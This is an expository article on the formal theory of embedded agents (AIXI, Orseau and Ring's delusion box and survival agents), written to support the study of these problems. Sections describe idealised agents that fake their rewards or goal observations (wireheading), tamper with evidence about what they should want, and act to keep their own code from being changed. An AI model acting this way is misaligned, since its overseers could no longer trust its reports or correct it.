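# Space-time embedded intelligence: formal agents whose own code is part of the environment

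## The agent outside its world: AIXI, universal intelligence and bounded optimality

Space-time embedded intelligence is a formal definition of an intelligent agent whose program is part of the environment it acts on and is run by that environment. Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Mark Ring, then at the IDSIA research institute in Switzerland, proposed it in 2012 in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They wanted to correct an idealisation shared by the leading mathematical theories of intelligence. Those theories place the agent's program, its memory and the computer that runs it outside the world, where nothing that happens in the world can affect them.

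The new definition keeps most of the older mathematics and is hard to follow without knowing it. The relevant theories are Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg derived from AIXI, and Stuart Russell's account of the best program that a given machine can run.

### Actions, observations and value

All three use the agent-environment framework, in which the agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the framework with a guessing game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player wins both by correctly guessing whether zero, one or two heads will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar, or the lack of one, is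 the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. Comparing policies requires scoring futures, which Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, do with two functions. The utility function *u* gives every history a number between 0 and 1; for an agent that seeks reward, it equals the latest reward. The horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) sets how much step *k* counts when the agent decides at step *t*. It might equal 1 for the next hundred steps and 0 after that, or halve with every step.

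The value of a history *h* then comes from a recursion:

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

Here |*h*| is the length of the history, *ha* is the history followed by action *a*, and *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) is the probability the agent assigns to observing *o* next. The value of a history is therefore its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action, and the value of an action is the probability-weighted average of the values of the histories that could follow it.

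Suppose an agent has two steps to live and two levers, and both steps count in full. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. Lever B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the first case. If the agent pulls A first, it learns nothing about B, so A still looks better at the second step (0.5 against 0.4) and the total is 1.0. If it pulls B first, then with probability 0.4 it gets 1, pulls B again and ends with 2. With probability 0.6 it gets 0, switches to A and ends with 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent pulls B first, because what it learns makes up for the lower expected reward on that pull. This choice depends on the horizon function. If only the first step counted, A would be better, and if the second step counted half, the two openings would tie at 0.75.

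### The universal prior and AIXI

The 0.4 in that example was arbitrary. An agent that knows almost nothing about its world needs such a number for every world it might be in, and Hutter takes these numbers from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s work on prediction.

The underlying idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. The choice of computer changes these lengths by at most a constant. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but an algorithm can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

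*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models environments as programs that read the agent's actions and output observations and rewards. A program *ℓ* bits long gets a prior weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>. This universal prior gives every computable environment some weight and simpler ones more. As the history grows, the agent discards every program whose output doesn't match the observations and rewards it has received. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

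In the lever example, a difference of two bits in program length can decide whether the agent explores. Suppose the two versions of lever B are the only remaining programs, and the generous version takes two more bits to write. Their probabilities are then 1/5 for the generous version and 4/5 for the other. With two steps, pulling B first is worth 0.8 against 1.0 for A, so the agent pulls A and never finds out what B does. With five steps, pulling B first is better again, at 2.6 against 2.5.

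AIXI is the reward-seeking agent that uses the universal prior. At step *k*, planning as far as step *m*, it takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where the last sum runs over every program *q* that would answer the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> … *a*<sub>*m*</sub> with exactly the observations and rewards in question. This is the recursion from before, written out in full, with the universal prior in place of *ρ*.

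The best argument for the prior is Solomonoff's theorem about pure prediction. If a computable process generates the data, the universal prior's expected squared errors, summed over an infinite future, total at most about 0.35 times the complexity of that process plus a constant. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that acts. Its predictions converge along the history it experiences, but an agent that keeps pulling lever A can predict A perfectly and never learn that B was better. Hutter therefore presents AIXI's universal optimality as something he expects. He does prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. He also defines an ordering of agents by intelligence, in which AIXI comes first by construction because the ordering ranks agents by the quantity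 that AIXI maximises.

AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*. This version needs computation on the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> per cycle.

### Legg's measure

AIXI is a single agent. Legg turned the construction round so that it scores any agent. He and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence, and drew out what these had in common: an individual interacts with something outside it, succeeds by some standard, and copes with situations that it could not fully anticipate. Their own summary is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula:

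$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

The score of a policy *π* is the sum, over all computable environments *ν*, of its expected total reward *V* in *ν* multiplied by the weight 2^(−*K*(*ν*)), where *K*(*ν*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *ν*. An environment with a complexity of 30 bits therefore has about a millionth of the weight of one with 10 bits. Legg admits only environments whose lifetime reward never exceeds 1, so the sum stays finite without a separate horizon function. AIXI has the highest score of any policy.

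*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments, but criticizes the weights for their appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. As the lever example suggests, this is a fair criticism of a number that is supposed to measure intelligence. It matters much less for Orseau and Ring's definitions, which leave the prior *ρ* open and treat AIXI's as a special case. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure can be computed only in the limit, so it is hard to turn into a test. This matters little for Orseau and Ring, who wanted a definition.

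### Bounded optimality

Orseau and Ring were more bothered that the top-scoring agent would never do anything, because it would compute forever before its first action. Russell had worked on this problem before AIXI existed. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed looking for the best program that a particular machine can run, instead of the best action.

They call the machine an architecture, *M*, and define it as a fixed interpreter. At each time step *M* runs the agent's program for a limited number of instructions, updates the program's internal state and emits an action. If the program has not finished thinking, the action may be empty. A program is bounded-optimal when it has the highest expected utility of all programs that *M* can run:

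$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and the language 𝓛<sub>*M*</sub> contains every program that runs on *M*.

Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searches the game tree to the end picks the perfect move but loses on time, because it doesn't account for how long its search takes. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite, though enormous, number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected score under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal, even if nobody can find it.

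In simpler settings one can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider three decision procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. With a known deadline at 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure, since the 7-second one finishes too late. If the deadline instead falls at random within 10 seconds, running all three from fastest to slowest gives an expected quality of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the slowest alone. The slowest never finishes in that sequence, but the machine can return the best answer completed so far whenever the deadline arrives.

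Bounded optimality is a step towards physical agents because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, so Russell's agent can act too late. AIXI never does, because its definition ignores computation time.

### What "dualist" means

Still, both agents compute outside their environment. Hutter describes the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on tapes). They share one tape for actions and one for observations, and each has a work tape that the other cannot reach. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment's next state depends on its present state and the agent's action, and that state includes neither the agent's program nor the machine that runs it. A slow program may do worse, but nothing that happens in the environment can slow the processor, wipe the memory or edit the program.

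Orseau and Ring compare this with dualism in the philosophy of mind, the view that minds are distinct from physical things. A dualist agent computes its choices outside the environment, where nothing can alter how it chooses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of the same problem, illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who plays a video game with a screen, a controller and a mind big enough to hold every game he might be playing. Alexei never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. His counterpart Emmy is part of the world she acts on and smaller than it. AIXI is an extreme version of Alexei. It considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

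The assumption enters the mathematics in the recursion for value, which takes a maximum over the agent's next action, and then over the one after that. Orseau and Ring observe in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (in *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2011) that this presumes the same agent will make every later decision. If lever B also rewires whoever pulls it, so that they pull B ever after, the agent can no longer switch to A when B turns out to give no reward. Opening with B is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and A is the better choice. An agent that considers only the two original versions of lever B still calculates that opening with B is worth 1.1, and pulls it.

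A dualist agent can still foresee some physical dangers, as Orseau explained to Luke Muehlhauser in a 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. The agent's sensors and limbs belong to the environment even though its mind does not, so it can predict that a falling anvil will destroy them and end its rewards. Orseau thought the traditional framework quite safe to use as long as one can treat the skull as unbreakable and the brain as immune to ageing, drugs, heat and the like. This assumption is harder to justify for software, since a program is easier to tamper with than a brain. How much a dualist agent loses in practice was largely unclear until later theorems.

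Orseau and Ring dropped the assumption in stages over four papers. The work won a theory prize at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence and a best-idea award at the 2012 one. *Self-Modification and Mortality* allows the agent to rewrite its own code and the environment to read that code. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, from the same conference, gives the agent control over its own observations and then allows the environment to overwrite the code as well, although an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs it. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, from 2012, leaves the code alone and allows the agent's memory to be altered. Its companion, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, moves both code and memory into the environment and removes the outside computer.

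## Four kinds of agent, the Simpleton Gambit and the delusion box

An agent that can rewrite its own code needs some standard for judging the rewrite. In the two 2011 papers, that standard consists of a utility function and a horizon function. Orseau and Ring define four agents that differ only in these two functions and share the same planning recursion, prior *ρ* and set of actions. Any difference in behaviour must therefore come from what an agent counts as success and when it counts it.

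### The definitions

Ring and Orseau define the four agents as follows, where *t* is the step at which the agent decides, *k* is a future step and *m* is a constant.

| Agent | Utility *u*(*h*) | Horizon *w*(*t*, *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 if *k* − *t* ≤ *m*, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(*t* − *k*) |
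| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 if *k* − *t* ≤ *m*, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −*ρ*(*h*) | 1 if *k* − *t* = *m*, otherwise 0 |

The reward-seeking agent's window of *m* steps moves along with it, so it never reaches the end of its own horizon.

The goal-seeking agent can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success, to 1/8 after three steps and 1/1,024 after ten. By definition, whether the agent has reached its goal depends only on its observations. A robot with the goal of building a wall therefore has, strictly speaking, the goal of receiving the observations that a finished wall would produce.

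The prediction-seeking agent always predicts the observation that is most likely under *ρ*. It chooses only its actions, so it can raise its score only by steering towards situations that are easy to predict.

For the knowledge-seeking agent, *ρ*(*h*) is the combined prior weight of all the environments that would have produced the history *h*. Every surprise eliminates environments and lowers that weight, so the agent does best when it has ruled out as much as possible by step *t* + *m*. Suppose it can open one of two doors. Behind the first, two things are equally likely, and whichever turns up, half the weight remains. Behind the second, one thing has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining weight averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent opens the first door. (Utilities in this framework should run from 0 to 1, and −*ρ*(*h*) runs from −1 to 0, but adding 1 to it would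 not change any choice.)

Each agent also has an informed version, which plans with the true environment in place of *ρ*. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agents to end up behaving like the informed ones. For reward-seekers this was already doubtful when they wrote, because AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour, as Orseau himself points out in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011).

### The Simpleton Gambit

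Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let the environment read the agent's code but not write to it. Even read access breaks with the dualist agent-environment framework, where the environment receives only actions and so must treat two programs alike if they always act alike. An environment that reads code can reward one of them and not the other.

The Simpleton Gambit is an offer that is possible only in such an environment. The agent gets a great reward if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action. Every action here includes choosing the agent's next code, and the simpleton always chooses its own, so the agent can't go back. Orseau and Ring use the offer to discuss whether each of their four agents would modify itself to its own detriment. The paper's title mentions mortality because an agent that can rewrite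 itself until it no longer optimises its utility function can, in that sense, die.

What counts as a great reward depends on the utility function. The reward-seeker can never receive a reward above 1, so the best possible offer is an unbroken run of 1s. The LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility maximiser accepts the offer, because no other action would give it as much utility. The entry adds that an agent that wrongly believes it faces the gambit will do very badly, because it gives up its ability to act and gets nothing in return.

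How sure the agent must be that the offer is genuine depends on how it plans. Suppose it looks ten steps ahead and expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it refuses, or 6 in total. Accepting a genuine offer earns it 10 in total, while accepting a false one turns it into a simpleton that collects perhaps 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. If *p* is the probability that the offer is genuine, the agent should accept when 10*p* + (1 − *p*) > 6, that is, when *p* is above about 56%.

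An agent that plans with the dualist recursion accepts the offer when *p* is far too low. It assumes that it will still be choosing its actions after the rewrite, so it expects a false offer to cause only one bad step before it returns to normal, for a total of 0.1 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.5. It therefore accepts at any *p* above 11%. The agent cannot test the offer first, because accepting is irreversible, so it must estimate *p* from its prior and what it has seen happen elsewhere.

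Even an agent with a perfect forecast must judge the future by some set of goals, either those it has now or those its rewritten program would have. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later worked out the consequences of each choice in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

### The delusion box

An agent can defeat its designers' purpose without changing its own code. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which is meant to make it explore. It soon discovers that it can earn the reward by driving in circles.

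The delusion box is the general form of such a shortcut. Ring and Orseau split the environment in two: an inner environment, and a box that sits between it and the agent. Each action also has two parts. One part, *a*<sup>e</sup>, goes to the inner environment, which answers with an observation *o*<sup>e</sup>. The other part, *d*, is a program for the box. The box runs the program on the answer, and the agent receives the result:

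$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The program *d* initially passes everything on unchanged. The agent can then replace it with any program, including one that ignores the inner environment and always returns the same output. For simplicity, the inner environment can't access *d*. In a real machine, the box might be the cable between a camera and a processor, or the software that records the score.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard called the delusion box "in a sense a formalization" of wireheading. The term goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat so that they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Yampolskiy (2014) counts counterfeiting among the human versions of wireheading, on the grounds that money ought to measure value to society and counterfeiters produce the measure directly.

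Ring and Orseau make four claims about the box, one for each agent. They call them statements and support them with arguments, not proofs.

**Statement 1: the reward-seeker uses the box.** The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be its credence that the box exists and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying the box is worth at least *P* · 1, even if the agent gets nothing in worlds without a box. Not using it is worth at most *r̄* in worlds with a box, and at most 1 in worlds without one:

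$$v_{\text{yes}} > P, \qquad v_{\text{no}} < P\,\bar r + (1-P) = 1 - P(1-\bar r)$$

The agent must therefore prefer the box once *P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*). Collecting the terms in *P* gives

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent uses the box once its credence passes 0.67 if the honest reward averages 0.5, or 0.91 if the honest reward averages 0.9. An agent that already gets full reward has no reason to switch.

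These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assumes that, in every world without a box, the honest agent gets a perfect reward and the agent that tries the box gets nothing. If honest work instead earns *r̄* in both kinds of world, the agent switches once *P* > *r̄*, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. If the agent can continue its honest work while it tries to program a box that may not exist, it loses no reward by trying, and any credence above zero is enough for it to try.

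The weaker premise is that *P* gets high enough. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to find this out. Like the agent that never pulled the generous lever, a reward-seeker with an unlucky prior might never find the box. Statement 1 therefore holds for a reward-seeker that has come to believe in the box, but is little help in estimating how many will.

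This agent can still function inside the box, because it needs to change only the number representing the reward and can leave the rest of the observation alone. Ring and Orseau compare it with a drug user who can still reason and take in information about the world.

**Statement 2: the goal-seeker uses the box.** Let *o*⁺ be the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, with length |*o*⁺|, and let the honest route take *l* steps. Programming the box to produce *o*⁺ is worth at least *P* · 2^(−|*o*⁺|), and the honest route is worth 2^(−*l*). The agent uses the box no later than when

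$$P > 2^{\,|o^+|-l}$$

Suppose a robot's goal is a finished wall. If three observations are enough to satisfy the goal and building the wall takes ten steps, the threshold probability is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. The robot would try to fake its observations of the wall even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that a delusion box existed.

That figure depends more on the horizon function than on the box. Halving the value of success at every step makes the agent extremely impatient, so succeeding seven steps sooner multiplies the value by 128. If each step counted 99% as much as the one before, the threshold would be 0.99^7, or 93%. The argument also requires that faking success take less time than achieving it. With |*o*⁺| = *l* the threshold rises to 1, and the agent has no reason to use the box.

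**Statement 3: the prediction-seeker uses the box.** The argument relies on a bound on the number of mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each time the agent predicts wrongly, it discards every environment that made the same prediction, which removes at least half the remaining weight. An environment that starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*) and is never discarded therefore has the largest remaining weight after at most about *n* mistakes.

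Suppose the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−10), and the actual world, which is far more complex, has a weight of 2^(−1000). About ten mistakes are enough to convince the agent that there is a box, but learning the actual world could take a thousand. The agent therefore knows that it can program the box to output endless zeros, and never make a mistake again, long before it understands its surroundings. According to Ring and Orseau, the agent switches to the box once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight.

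They derive no threshold here, and the argument is looser than the other two. An agent that had already learned its world completely would predict it without error and gain nothing from the box. But the agent will probably find the box first, and once it sees only zeros it learns nothing more about the world, so it is unlikely to reach complete knowledge.

Unlike the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the environment. For now this does them no harm, because in these arguments nothing in the environment can damage an agent's code while it isn't looking.

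### Why the knowledge-seeker abstains

**Statement 4: the informed knowledge-seeker does not use the box consistently.** The agent tries to make *ρ*(*h*) as small as possible. While its own program is running in the box, it can predict all the output, because it wrote the program. Such output fits every world that contains a box, so the weight of the history can't fall below the combined weight of those worlds. With the numbers from Statement 3, the agent would be stuck at 2^(−10), while continued study of the inner environment could bring the weight down towards 2^(−1000).

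Orseau told Muehlhauser in an interview that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". Information theory has a similar general result, the data processing inequality. Processing a signal cannot make it more informative about its source, so a box that edits observations can at best leave the agent as well informed as it would be without the box.

The word "consistently" in the statement leaves room for the agent to try the box, since how the box works is something to learn. The statement covers only the informed version of the agent, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau's 2011 paper gives this expectation some support by proving that the learning agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that in the long run it explores as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

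### The detuned television

Orseau's proof works only for deterministic environments. In other environments, he told Muehlhauser, the agent may take noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He conceded that one could well consider this a form of self-delusion.

The problem is the utility −*ρ*(*h*). An agent that considers only deterministic worlds has to treat static as the output of some very long program. Each new speck on the screen rules out about half of the remaining programs, which lowers the weight of the history and so raises the utility, and the specks never stop coming. Letting the agent consider random environments doesn't help if the utility stays the same, because any particular long sequence of coin tosses is improbable even to someone who knows the coin is fair.

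Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this with a new agent, which they call KL-KSA. It scores an experience by how far the experience moves the agent's beliefs. If *b*(*ν* | *h*) is the probability that the agent gives to environment *ν* after history *h*, the information it gains by going from *h* to a longer history *h′* is

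$$\sum_\nu b(\nu\mid h')\,\log_2\frac{b(\nu\mid h')}{b(\nu\mid h)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name, and it is zero whenever the beliefs stay the same.

Suppose an agent can spend ten steps watching tosses of either a coin it knows to be fair or a trick coin that has two heads or two tails with equal probability. Ten tosses of the fair coin reduce the weight of the history to 1/1,024 of what it was, while ten tosses of the trick coin reduce it to 1/2. The old utility function therefore favours the fair coin, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. The new one assigns zero bits to the fair coin. It assigns one bit to the first toss of the trick coin and none to the other nine, so the agent moves on after the first toss.

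Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and they report toy experiments in which it behaves as expected. The traps illustrate the difference between seeking knowledge and seeking good predictions. In a pit where every observation is the same whatever the agent does, the agent can predict perfectly forever. The prediction-seeker would therefore value the pit highly, but an agent that scores changes in its beliefs gives it no value. It also gives no value to the delusion box, because it knows the box's output beforehand.

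Ring and Orseau ended their paper by suggesting that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their own agent would have been a poor choice for a world as noisy as ours. The repaired agent solves that problem, but people who build an agent normally want it to do something other than learn.

### Utility over a model of the world

Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by fakery, though he wasn't sure. Hibbard had already proposed another candidate in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which he wanted to work for agents with ordinary tasks. He started from how people handle the problem. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and this mattered to him. He cared about the state of the dogs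 in his mental model of the world, whatever he was seeing at the time, so a trick that made him see happy dogs would be of no use to him.

Hibbard turns this into a utility function with two steps. The agent first finds the model *q*₀ that best explains its history, weighing how well each candidate fits against its prior probability. It then computes utility from the model's internal states. The model is usually uncertain about these, so the agent averages over every sequence of states *z* that the model allows:

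$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

His main example is a tiny world with three switches, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is on if exactly one of *r* and *v* was on, except that one time in a hundred it is flipped. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace both readings with any values it chooses. Its utility is 1 whenever it guesses *r* correctly.

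An agent that keeps observing its environment can get *r* right every time, because *r* is the previous value of *s*. An agent that switches on the box has to calculate the sequence without observations, so it cannot see the random reversals as they accumulate. Under the rules of the example, its guesses are right about 96% of the time after seven steps without observations and 72% after seventy, and their accuracy keeps falling towards 50%. Hibbard proves that the agent, once it has learned the model, does not use the box, because its utility rises with the accuracy of its estimates and accurate estimates need observations.

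Hibbard notes that this does not contradict Statements 1 to 3. Ring and Orseau's results concern utilities defined on observations alone, while Hibbard's utility also depends on the agent's actions, through the model. The agent needs to account for its actions to work out that its readings come from its own box.

However, the example depends on those random reversals. Without them, the agent could learn the rules and then predict *r* forever with no further observation. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world his agent places no extra value on continued observation. It would then be indifferent to the box instead of avoiding it. This is a minor worry in practice, because the real world isn't that predictable. Hibbard also concedes that he has shown his point by example and hasn't proved it for any broad class of agents.

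A more serious limit is that the designer has to specify what in the model the agent should care about before the model exists. Hibbard's agent is given a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and looks for something in its learned model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work when the designers know nothing about the agent's world, but thinks it should work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world.

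### When the agent must learn what to want

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, examine Hibbard's reply formally. They split the state of the world into an inner state and a delusion function, which represents whatever the agent has done to its reward sensor. A reward-seeker maximises the sensor's reading, while Hibbard's kind of agent maximises a utility computed from the state, without using that reading. They find his argument convincing as far as it goes, and compare the two agents using the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that gives its user the most pleasant delusions, which the reward-seeker would enter and the utility maximiser would not.

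But the state includes the sensor, so some utility functions may directly assign high utility to self-delusion, for instance to states in which the sensor is stuck on "win". The reply works when utility depends only on the inner state. A designer who writes the function by hand can try to ensure this, but Everitt and Hutter think it will be very hard if the agent's internal representation is opaque, as in a neural network, or if the task is something like making humans happy.

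They show that the obvious solution, letting the agent learn its utility function from rewards or other feedback, brings back the delusion box problem. Suppose a chess agent is unsure which of two utility functions is right. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The one it considers more likely, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a lost game, and the other, with probability 1/3, assigns +1. Under its present beliefs, losing has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent ought to play on.

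But suppose the agent can lose on purpose and also jam its sensor so that it reads +1. Only the unlikely utility function gives +1 for a lost game, so the agent becomes certain that this function is the correct one and values losing at 1. It prefers this to a neutral position reached without tampering. The agent has faked the evidence about what it should want, rather than a reward.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if, in every state that could result, the agent's probability of observing each reward equals the probability implied by its beliefs about utility. With the jammed sensor, it expects +1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility imply a probability of 1/3, so the action is forbidden. They prove that the restricted agent chooses as if it were maximising utility according to its present beliefs. In a toy world with five inner states and four possible sensor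 settings, the plain reward-seeker always chose the setting that reports the maximum reward. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent was permitted to reach only states with an accurate sensor.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It rules out only the incentive for self-delusion, so the agent might still delude itself by accident, or someone else might delude it. The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs about rewards agree with its beliefs about utility whenever the sensor is accurate. How to guarantee this agreement in general remained an open question.

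An agent that learns its goals from people can also go wrong by changing those people, without tampering with its sensors. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes adding an argument to the utility function so that the agent evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If the agent must judge future outcomes by people's current values, it gains nothing by changing their future values.

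## Survival when the environment can overwrite the agent's code

In the arguments so far, nothing outside the agent could change its code. The delusion box altered only what the agent saw, and the Simpleton Gambit needed the agent's consent. In the last part of their paper on delusion and survival, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Orseau doubted that real software would be protected from such changes. He told Muehlhauser that future general AIs will probably face a gigantic number of attempts to crack and modify them.

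### The fully modifiable agent

A fully modifiable agent outputs three things at each step: a program *d* for the delusion box, an action *a*<sup>e</sup> for the inner environment, and a description *c′* of the program it proposes to be next. The environment returns an observation and a program *c*, which may or may not be the one the agent proposed:

$$a_t=\langle d_t,\, a^e_t,\, c'_t\rangle, \qquad o_t=\langle o''_t,\, c_t\rangle$$

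An infinitely fast computer outside the environment then runs *c*<sub>*t*</sub> to choose the next action. The agent fully controls its own code if the environment always returns the proposed program, but an environment that ignores the proposal can replace the agent's code with any program.

The agent has to plan for this, so its initial program *c*<sub>0</sub> does not use the ordinary recursion, with its maximum over the agent's own next action. It picks the action with the highest value under

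$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\big], \qquad h'=hao$$

The action *c*(*h′*), which the returned program *c* will take after the history *h′*, now replaces the maximum. An agent that expects to come back as a simpleton therefore assumes it will take the simpleton's one action at every later step, and scores the result with its own utility function. It would not make the dualist planner's mistake in the Simpleton Gambit of expecting to return to normal after a false offer.

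### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau's four agents all have fully modifiable versions, and the paper adds a fifth, the survival agent. Its utility is 1 at every step where its code equals its original code (*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub>) and 0 at every other step. It uses the reward-seeker's horizon function, which weights the next *m* steps equally.

The comparison of codes is literal, so a program that behaved identically but differed in one character would score 0. Nothing else about the agent, such as its memory or its usefulness, affects the score. The survival agent also can't fake its survival, because *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the program that the outside computer runs next and so doesn't pass through the delusion box. Ring and Orseau find it intuitively clear that this agent will leave the box alone, since it values information about threats to its code and the box supplies none.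 They allow for one exception, an environment that overwrites any agent that does *not* use the box.

Knowing its surroundings helps the survival agent avoid danger, so it explores as far as it expects to be safe. According to Statement 5, in some environments it will stop exploring for good. Ring and Orseau's example has two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent alone. Action 0 deletes its program for one step, and then the environment restores it. The rest of the observation is always 0, so the deletion itself works as a punishment.

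Suppose the agent counts survival over the next 100 steps and has credence *p* that it is in this environment. If it tries action 0 once more, it loses *p* steps of survival on average. In the other environments, action 0 might lead to something useful, such as a way round some danger, but this can't save more than 100 steps, so the average gain is at most 100(1 − *p*) steps. Once *p* exceeds 100/101, or about 99%, the agent never tries action 0 again. A window of 1,000 steps raises this threshold to about 99.9%. As long as action 1 keeps working as expected, the agent sees nothing that could lower *p*.

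If the real environment changes after the last try, so that action 0 becomes harmless or becomes the only way to survive a new threat, the agent doesn't find out. The same defect occurs outside survival problems and can make AIXI stop exploring too early. Ring and Orseau take their proof technique from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI.

### The reward-seeker as a survivor

Statement 6, the paper's best-known result, is that under certain conditions the optimal informed reward-seeker, which already knows its environment, is equivalent to the optimal survival agent.

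The conditions are deliberately simple and allow only two programs ever to run, the original reward-seeker and a simpleton. The simpleton always sends the same action to the inner environment, programs the box to output 0, and names itself as its successor. The observation can hold both the box's output and everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so the agent can fake its reward without losing information about the inner environment.

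If the original program chose the last action, the reward is 1, because an optimal agent programs the box to report 1. Conversely, if the reward is 1, the original program must have chosen the last action, because the only alternative is the simpleton, which always gets 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact. The two agents therefore have the same utility function in effect, and they have the same horizon function by definition, so they behave alike.

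Ring and Orseau say the argument applies more generally, and that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box can "under reasonable circumstances" behave precisely like survival agents. How far the argument generalises depends on which of its conditions can be dropped.

The restriction to two programs matters most. Suppose the environment could also install a one-line program that only sets the box to 1 and names itself as its successor. As long as nothing threatened the new program, the reward-seeker would be indifferent between keeping its own code and being replaced by that program, while the survival agent would resist this replacement as firmly as replacement by the simpleton. The reward-seeker therefore protects the arrangement that produces its reward, and protects its own code only when no other program would maintain that arrangement equally well.

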